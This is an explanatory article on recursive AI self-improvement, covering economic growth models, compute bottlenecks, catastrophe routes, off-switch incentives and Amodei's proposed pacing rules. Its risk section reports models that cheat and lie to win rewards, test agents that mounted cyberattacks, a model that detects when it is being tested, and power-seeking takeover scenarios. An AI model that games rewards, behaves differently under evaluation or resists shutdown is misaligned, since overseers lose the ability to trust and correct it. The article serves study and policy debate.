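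The model also leaves out any improvement in the quality of AI labour. Since A is efficiency, the equation describes only a growing quantity of labour, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards this as a rough lower bound, because an AI workforce could also work on making itself more intelligent. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. If he is right, λ is low and acceleration is less likely.

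### Why real limits stop the formula

Nobody working on these models seems to expect a real machine to reach infinity. With a ratio of 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the fiftieth doubling would take less than ten hours. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so the equation would stop matching reality long before then.

Ord makes this precise with what he calls the generation time, the time from one improvement to the next. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every small gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, an improvement helps only once it is finished and in use. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains per round.

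Growth can therefore reach infinity at a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord discusses a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that speed reaches infinity after four years. For this to happen in reality, chip factories would have to speed up along with the AIs' thinking.

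Self-improvement loops vary widely in how long each cycle takes. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a better method for the main stage of training takes months to produce results, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements first, because each changes only a small part of the system. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another 2026 model, the loop's behaviour also depends partly on how long a gain in capability takes to speed up research.

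A itself also has limits. Even a perfect algorithm could get only so much out of a given chip, and a system can't learn about things it has no data on. Ord suggests that an explosion might begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. We can't tell from the theory whether it would level off just above human ability or far beyond it. Growth could also be dangerous without continuing toward infinity. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

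Some measures of ability can become infinite after only a small improvement. Ord's example is the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when a system goes from nearly 100% to 100% correct on some set of tasks. The time horizon has the same weakness. An agent with an infinite horizon on a particular set of computer tasks could do tasks of that kind without fail, but it might still be poor at learning new ones.

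### The compute bottleneck

The growth equation holds computing power constant but assumes that a growing number of researchers can all be put to full use. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes a lot of computing power. A company that grew to a million AI researchers without adding chips would have a long queue for experiments. The blog post *The AI explosion might never happen* raises this problem and also notes that training runs can take months. One reader broadly accepted the concern but thought that an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson pointed to less than a year, and probably weeks, between full automation and superintelligence.

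Economists describe such a situation with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine. Let L be research labour and E the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. With equal shares, research output is

Y = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are interchangeable when ρ is 1, and the formula becomes the square root of L times E when ρ is 0. Below 0, the scarcer input limits how much the other can add to output. If ρ is negative and E stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

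| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 15 times | 100 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No limit |

A seemingly small change in ρ thus makes the difference between a minor speed-up and a very large one. The cap limits the speed of research, so software can keep improving after research reaches it. But a larger workforce no longer helps, so λ drops out of the growth equation, leaving only the rising difficulty of ideas. With β at 1, software then improves by the same absolute amount each year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If software would double in the first year at today's pace, an unlimited workforce would improve it about 33-fold in that year with a cap of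 32, and threefold with a cap of 2.

One reply is that researchers can get more from the compute they have by running smaller experiments, choosing them better, or stopping failing ones early. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips. This reply works only if small experiments are a good guide to large models, and there is some evidence against that. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that improvements in AI algorithms have helped mostly at large scale. If the best new methods need enormous training runs to be worth using, a company with fixed compute can't benefit from them.

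Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible way around this. Perhaps researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. An AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on small runs. University laboratories with little compute already do this to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

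### Estimates of the parameters

We can estimate λ/β without measuring either exponent separately. If software and research inputs have each grown at a steady rate, λ/β equals software's growth rate divided by that of research inputs. For chips, density that doubles every two years grows at about 35% a year, and an 18-fold increase in researchers over roughly four decades is about 7% a year, so the ratio is around 5. By this simple calculation, chip progress would have accelerated if chips could have done the research themselves, even though ideas about chips became much harder to find. Thorstad's best example therefore doesn't establish his conclusion, although the calculation leaves out the rising cost of building factories.

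For software, the estimates are closer to the threshold. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher in some other fields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, concluded from this kind of evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated all AI research. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which covers both quick fading and rapid acceleration.

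Much of the uncertainty comes from the data. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, measured by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. One estimate is 3 times a year for the main stage of training. Two others, which cover the whole process of building a model, are 3.5 and 10 times a year. Research inputs are also hard to count because companies publish little about how many of their staff do research or how much compute each activity uses.

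The evidence on ρ is weaker. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), fitted production functions to data from leading AI companies. Labour and compute could easily replace each other in one version, but research needed both in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying research teams' labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

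### *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, and his eight co-authors are mostly economists. Their paper replaces the assumption that AI does all the research with measurements of how much it helps now. They describe their main result as "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than "recursive self-improvement", which people define in very different ways. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stop growing.

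Their basic tool is the elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. In the loop that matters most, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. After some rearrangement, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

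The first term is λ/β under another name. In the simpler model the other two terms together equalled 1, because doubling the software doubled the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues estimate each from data:

- They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs appear to have roughly tripled each year.
- They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Doubling a model's training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In their units, this makes the third term about 6.5.
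- They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would double research effort, just enough to keep up the pace. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

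Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, short of the required 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also say that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research effort, because research also needs compute.

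The conclusion depends heavily on a few rough inputs. Multiplying the three terms for other values that appear in the paper gives the following strengths, where anything above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | If algorithms improve 3 times a year | If algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
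| 2 times (top of a METR survey of technical workers) | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times (bottom of the same survey) | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only the most optimistic pair of inputs passes the threshold, and both inputs are doubtful. But published estimates can reverse the answer, which is one reason not to rely on the paper's figure of 9%. Another is that the figure is an average over more than a year. If, hypothetically, productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level during the last five of the 16 points, the gain over that stretch would have been about 15% a point, almost exactly what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

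Other changes would weaken the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than the paper assumes, the same progress in algorithms implies a lower return to research. In a METR experiment the paper describes, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept getting results from larger sums.

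An acceleration could also be real but temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used by that process, the total would fall only by half. Likewise, if the code running on the chips already achieves 50% of its possible speed, research can at most double its speed. AI tends to be most helpful where it can check results easily, as with the speed of a program, and less helpful with the basic design of models.

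The acceleration might also remain narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, proving theorems and writing software while its other abilities improved slowly for lack of suitable data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that programs can check mathematical answers and code, so companies can generate practice material for these subjects in bulk. Most other work can't be checked automatically. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they think it could spread, for example if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns new tasks from very few examples.

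Money creates further feedback loops. More capable models earn more revenue or attract more investment, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models more capable. These loops could sustain acceleration even if the algorithmic loop alone were too weak. The main estimate leaves them out for simplicity and because they work more slowly. They also depend on public acceptance. According to the paper, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

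In comments on the paper published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call their estimates "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They found no overwhelming reason to expect the process to fizzle out, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord has a more basic reservation about all such measurements. A strength above or below 1 today is some evidence about the future, but whether growth explodes depends on the whole later course of the process, because a weak loop can strengthen and a strong one can run out.

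### Naam's calculation and the other side

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, used the Cunningham model but was more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply a factor of only about 1.8 (1 divided by 0.56).

The gap is about as large as the disagreement over how much AI helps researchers. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With the paper's other values unchanged, this implies that AI made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey and far below what Anthropic's staff reported. Such self-reports tend to be too high, so Naam's range is plausible, but it would change substantially if the true gain were even twofold.

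Naam gave several further reasons for doubt, which the economics blogger Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI's data suggested that AI could automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should bring a smaller increase in speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view from their own model, in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute will bring increasing repetition and waste, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

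Naam conceded that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His point that progress wasn't accelerating has held up least well, because METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, as *Iron Makes Iron* recounts. That estimate doesn't refute his calculation, because AI can double the speed of progress once and still be too weak to keep it accelerating.

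The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the other side, thinks the loop could strengthen abruptly. AI went from unreliable arithmetic to advanced mathematics within a few years because companies could check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. Patel argues that AI research can be checked and practiced in the same way, and that it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week. He also expects such researchers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, which would ease the shortage of data.

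The comparison with mathematics is the weak point because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas testing a new way of training large models may take weeks on thousands of chips. If compute stayed fixed, 50 times as much research labour would speed up research about twofold with ρ at −1 and fivefold with ρ at −0.2. For progress to be as fast as Patel describes, automated researchers would have to learn more from each experiment, or companies would have to keep buying chips almost as fast as they add researchers.

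## Theory: how faster AI progress could cause mass harm, and the objections

Whether AI speeds up research twofold or fiftyfold, people who warn of a catastrophe still have to explain how better AI would lead to one. Much of their case took its present form in 2023, within months of Auto-GPT's release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, explained how a dangerous autonomous system might come about in *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside covered a wider range of dangers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, including terrorism, races between companies or armies, and careless organisations. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by Frederik Federspiel and colleagues in the journal *BMJ Global Health*, called for a moratorium on self-improving general AI until effective regulation existed.

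Together, these works describe three routes to mass harm: an AI system seizes power for its own ends, people use AI to attack others, or AI progresses too fast for any precaution to keep up. These routes can combine, but the arguments for them rest on different premises and can fail for different reasons.

### A misaligned system that gains power

Bengio assumes that the brain is a kind of machine, so computers can in principle match it. He expects them to exceed human ability because they can copy what they learn to one another and hold far more information than people can. He argues that such a system could do catastrophic harm without any hostility towards people if it acts on its own and its goals do not include human welfare.

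The argument that an AI with different goals from ours would seize power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help an agent whether its goal was to cure malaria or to make paperclips.

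Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves it a choice of *n* others. Suppose we pick its aim at random, so that each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent then prefers to keep running with probability

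n / (n + 1)

That is 75% with three other outcomes and 99% with ninety-nine. Staying in operation is usually better simply because it keeps more options open.

But developers don't pick aims at random, and an agent trained to finish its job and stop has no reason to keep running. Seeking power can also be unnecessary and risky. An agent looking for a shop's best month for umbrella sales needs to read the receipts. Taking over the shop's bank account wouldn't help, and trying might get the agent shut down. An agent has reason to take power from people only if less drastic means won't achieve its aim and its chance of successfully taking power is high enough to justify the risk. Self-improvement mostly affects the second condition, since a more capable system is more likely to succeed.

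Federspiel and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could learn to bypass the constraints in its code and develop purposes of its own. They don't explain where these purposes would come from, and many people doubt that a language model could have any. A model computes a reply when a program calls it and does nothing between calls. Evolution gave animals hunger and fear of death because these helped them survive, and nothing comparable shaped language models. Their training data contains many descriptions of ambition, but a model can describe ambition without having it. Auto-GPT's goals were a few lines in a prompt, which its user could delete.

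This is a good objection to the idea that ambition appears automatically with intelligence. It is weaker against an agent that already has a goal, because a dangerous plan needs only a goal and the competence to pursue it. Someone can type the goal in, as the creator of ChaosGPT did. Besides training models to predict text, companies now also reward them for completing tasks. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that this produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

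Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He believes an attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 unfolded much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. These exceptions are large because, although breaking rules to score well on a test is evidence of misalignment, a takeover would require goals that extend well beyond the test and persist after it ends.

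In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the danger seriously but rejects what he regards as a hidden assumption in one version of the argument, that a system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In *on the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter replied that people had argued carefully for this conclusion, and that even a complicated set of preferences can produce ruthless behaviour. The disagreement matters because a system that, like most people, has many competing habits and scruples might abandon a plan that conflicted with some of them. Today's models seem closer to Amodei's description, but nobody knows whether the scruples would survive many rounds of models training their successors.

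### Attackers with stronger tools

Misuse requires only a person who wants to do enormous damage and a model that supplies what the person lacks. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Noah Smith says there is a substantial chance that AI will design viruses that kill most people within a decade or two. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a lone individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue agent releases them.

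Hendrycks and colleagues stress that if millions of people had access to a powerful enough model, very few would need to misuse it to cause mass harm. For an attack to succeed, the attacker must get hold of the model, the model must remove whatever prevented the attack before, and the defences must fail. The second condition is the most doubtful. Someone with a design for a virus still has to obtain materials, make the virus and keep it working, which takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. AI could weaken this barrier by guiding a beginner through each step, and the best way to find out whether it does is to measure how much it helps people with real laboratory work.

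Faster progress makes this route more dangerous by shortening the warning time. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. An ability that first appears in a closely guarded American model could therefore be available to download about a year later, and no company could then withdraw it. If AI also doubled the pace of Chinese companies' progress, they could reach the same level in half the time.

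Defenders would also have the new tools, usually before attackers do. They have more money than most attackers, can legally inspect their own systems, and can get early access to a new model from its developer. When they fix a software flaw, they remove it permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be one of the best defences against careless or malicious AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his claim that Anthropic had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

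Finding a flaw helps only if someone installs the fix, though, and many hospitals and small firms take months to do so. The imbalance is worse in biology. A virus can spread around the world while a vaccine is still in trials, and better software does little to speed up vaccine manufacturing. Defenders also have to succeed nearly every time. If they have an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Giving defenders the same tools as attackers might therefore be enough to protect well-maintained computers, but not populations exposed to a new disease.

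### Progress that outruns testing and law

A catastrophe could also happen because nobody had time to prevent it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. His argument depends on the assumptions that new abilities bring new dangers, that precautions take a minimum time to prepare, and that companies will not wait until they are ready. If these assumptions hold, capabilities grow faster than protections even if everyone involved means well.

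*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a small accident at OpenAI. A coding error reversed the reward in a training run, and the model learned to produce text as sexually explicit as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The error did no harm because the model was weak and nobody outside the team was using it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that accidents happen even in organisations without hostile staff or competitive pressure, and they recommend several layers of defence because any single layer will have weaknesses.

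Passing a law takes longer than a night of AI training. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises him for relying on transparency rules first and binding rules later, citing how long California took to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for advanced AI. The state passed it in September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If AI doubled the speed of progress, the next 34 months would bring nearly six years of progress at the old rate.

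Rules can also apply at the wrong stage. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) observes that the cyberattacks by AI agents in summer 2026 happened during development and testing, before the companies had released the models. A law requiring tests before release would have applied too late to prevent them. Testing also gets harder when models can recognise it. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

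Slow precautions matter only if there is a danger to guard against, so this third route would mainly make the other two worse. The argument's weak point is its assumption that precautions cannot speed up. AI could help to write tests, monitor other agents and search for flaws, although someone would then have to check its work.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the long process in which people learn to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A tenfold speedup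 in AI research would therefore not make hospitals, courts and power companies change ten times faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they treat as the ability to change one's environment. The most intelligent people rarely run countries. Power depends on money, allies, machinery and legal authority, and those who have these things tend to defend them. An AI system would likewise need people to connect it to important equipment, and sensible organisations would first want to see it work reliably where mistakes do little harm. A system that turned everything into paperclips would presumably fail such a trial long before anyone gave it control of that equipment.

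One reply is that a computer connection already gives access to much of the physical world. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a system that has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and that runs as millions of copies working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than people. In his lectures, Christiano discusses AI's possible advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. A million fast workers that can copy themselves and earn money would resemble a large company or a state more than an isolated strategist.

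These advantages have limits because people provide the chips' electricity, cooling and replacements. A system that killed everyone before it could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. This makes early extinction by a power-seeking system less plausible. The argument applies less to a takeover in which people keep working under the system's direction, and not at all to a human attacker who doesn't care what happens afterwards.

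Recursive self-improvement also avoids much of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, without persuading outside customers or redesigning buildings. The gradual trials they describe protect a hospital that is deciding whether to buy a system, but would not have prevented the attacks that MacCarthy and Beier discuss. Noah Smith adds, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that a technology often spreads quickly through a particular industry once it becomes worth using, so slow average adoption can hide abrupt changes in individual industries.

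The objection is strongest against predictions that the whole economy will change within months. It is weaker against the cases that matter most for mass harm, where the harm begins inside an AI company or requires only one malicious user.

### Whether people could switch off the loop

A recursive loop that depends on large data centres seems easier to stop than a virus or a war. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and their owners can cut the power. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

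The June case shows how quickly a government can act, but it concerned access to finished models. Stopping a company's internal research is harder because outsiders may not know what is happening. The restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, and Ramzanali and Lenhart want laws written for AI to replace such improvised measures. Physical control is also weaker over a finished model than over a training run, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. An attacker or a rogue agent that copied the weights could run the model elsewhere after the original data centre was shut down.

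A capable agent might also resist. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when it would have reason not to in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

- acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average
- switching itself off is worth 0
- letting the user decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the user stops only the bad plan

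An agent that aims to do what its user wants, but is unsure what that is, does best by not disabling its off switch. This incentive disappears if the agent is certain its plan is good, and weakens if the user often judges badly. An agent with aims of its own doesn't have this incentive at all. Nobody has a reliable way to give a language model the right kind of uncertainty.

Most importantly, someone has to be willing to use the off switch. Rodriguez notes that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers, so even companies that all favour a slowdown may each refuse to go first. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that can stop the self-improvement loop may therefore be unwilling to pause it while it is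 still profitable and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Amodei's waiting period

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He wants companies to slow down instead. His outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader slowing of frontier progress.

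The speed limit is a wait before a new frontier model may help improve future ones. Häggström (2026) quotes the relevant passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei asks Congress for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

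A wait of this kind sets a minimum time between generations, which in Ord's analysis prevents growth from running to infinity. If every generation had to wait before working on the next, a year could fit at most 26 generations with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The rule would have little effect at today's pace and more if generations became much faster, which is the situation that worries people most. If a company produces a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day halt to all work would lengthen the cycle by about 12%. If AI had cut the cycle to 20 days, the same halt would lengthen it by 70%.

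The waiting period would be weaker in practice than these figures suggest, because people and older models can continue the research while the new model waits, and safety work is exempt. The period also starts only when a new model finishes training, so an agent that rewrote the scaffold around an existing model would apparently not trigger it.

### What the critics say

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. If a system nobody could stop were six generations away, he calculates, the 14-day rule would delay it by 84 days, and the proposed law by 12 to 18 months. He thinks Anthropic has a moral duty to adopt the longer wait whether or not its rivals do. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI-safety non-profit, also finds the proposed waits too short. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in the plan would stop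 progress from accelerating dramatically.

Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic keeps its promise. Tech Trenches, a software blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that the essay doesn't name anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The blog accepts that some delay took place, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is fair evidence of the delay, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic follows the 14-day rule.

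Evaluators inside the company could in principle do the checking. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He supports the proposed risk reports but worries that a company could technically meet the requirement while revealing little. In the Common Dreams article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future, so official approval could make dangerous work look respectable.

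Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts commentary. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but Tech Trenches found no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement in the statement. An American law would not bind Chinese companies. If they did not slow down and each wait shortened the American lead by its full length, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone after two to six generations of models. Amodei proposes combining the law with restrictions on chip exports and an agreement with China, so the plan depends on two further policies that Anthropic does not control.

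Another complaint is that the rules would protect the companies already ahead. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's earlier proposals would revive the charge. Government tests and resident evaluators cost a small company about as much as they cost Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, also objects that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who would have power over it.

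Albergotti believes Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but their proposal could still benefit the company. Its effect on competition would depend on the wording. A wait for every company near the frontier would preserve the leaders' advantage, while a wait only for models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders and let others catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than guesses about motive. In October it promoted a draft bill that would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies law and AI, said that this was the only federal bill the company had supported and that it did none of what the essay recommends. He agreed with many of the essay's proposals and challenged Anthropic to back a bill containing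 them.

Some critics doubt that slowing down is the right aim. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, with a temporary pause on advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Smith believes a complete halt is impossible, and that anything less only postpones an explosion if one is possible. Halving the rate of progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But he warns in *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of the loop could lead to rules against ordinary uses of AI in research that would harm medicine and economic growth.

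Fist and Khan, of the policy research group the Institute for Progress, would first prepare the means to slow AI progress and decide later whether to use them. This avoids most of the harm a needless slowdown would do if the danger proves exaggerated, but it assumes people will decide in time. Five extra years would also be worth more than Smith allows if people used them to secure laboratories, stockpile vaccines and learn how to test models that can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic says it used its six weeks partly to move staff to security work. That work makes a model's weights harder to steal but does little to show whether the model is safe.

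## Experiments in which models train on their own output

The case for an intelligence explosion assumes that AI systems can make themselves better. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on a small scale by training language models on text the models wrote themselves. The gains last because the training changes the models' weights, which Auto-GPT did not do. The models' output includes mistakes, so the experiments use an answer key, a program, a vote or the model's own ratings to pick out the good answers.

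The difficulty predates language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

### Learning from supplied answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. One round of their method has four steps:

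1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps only the reasoning that reached the right answer.
3. For each failed question, the model sees the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. A training run adjusts the original GPT-J on everything kept, leaving out the hints. The resulting model starts the next round.

Without the third step, the loop stops once the model solves no new problems, because failed questions contribute nothing to the training data.

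| Accuracy | GPT-J with worked examples | GPT-J trained on answers only | GPT-J after STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

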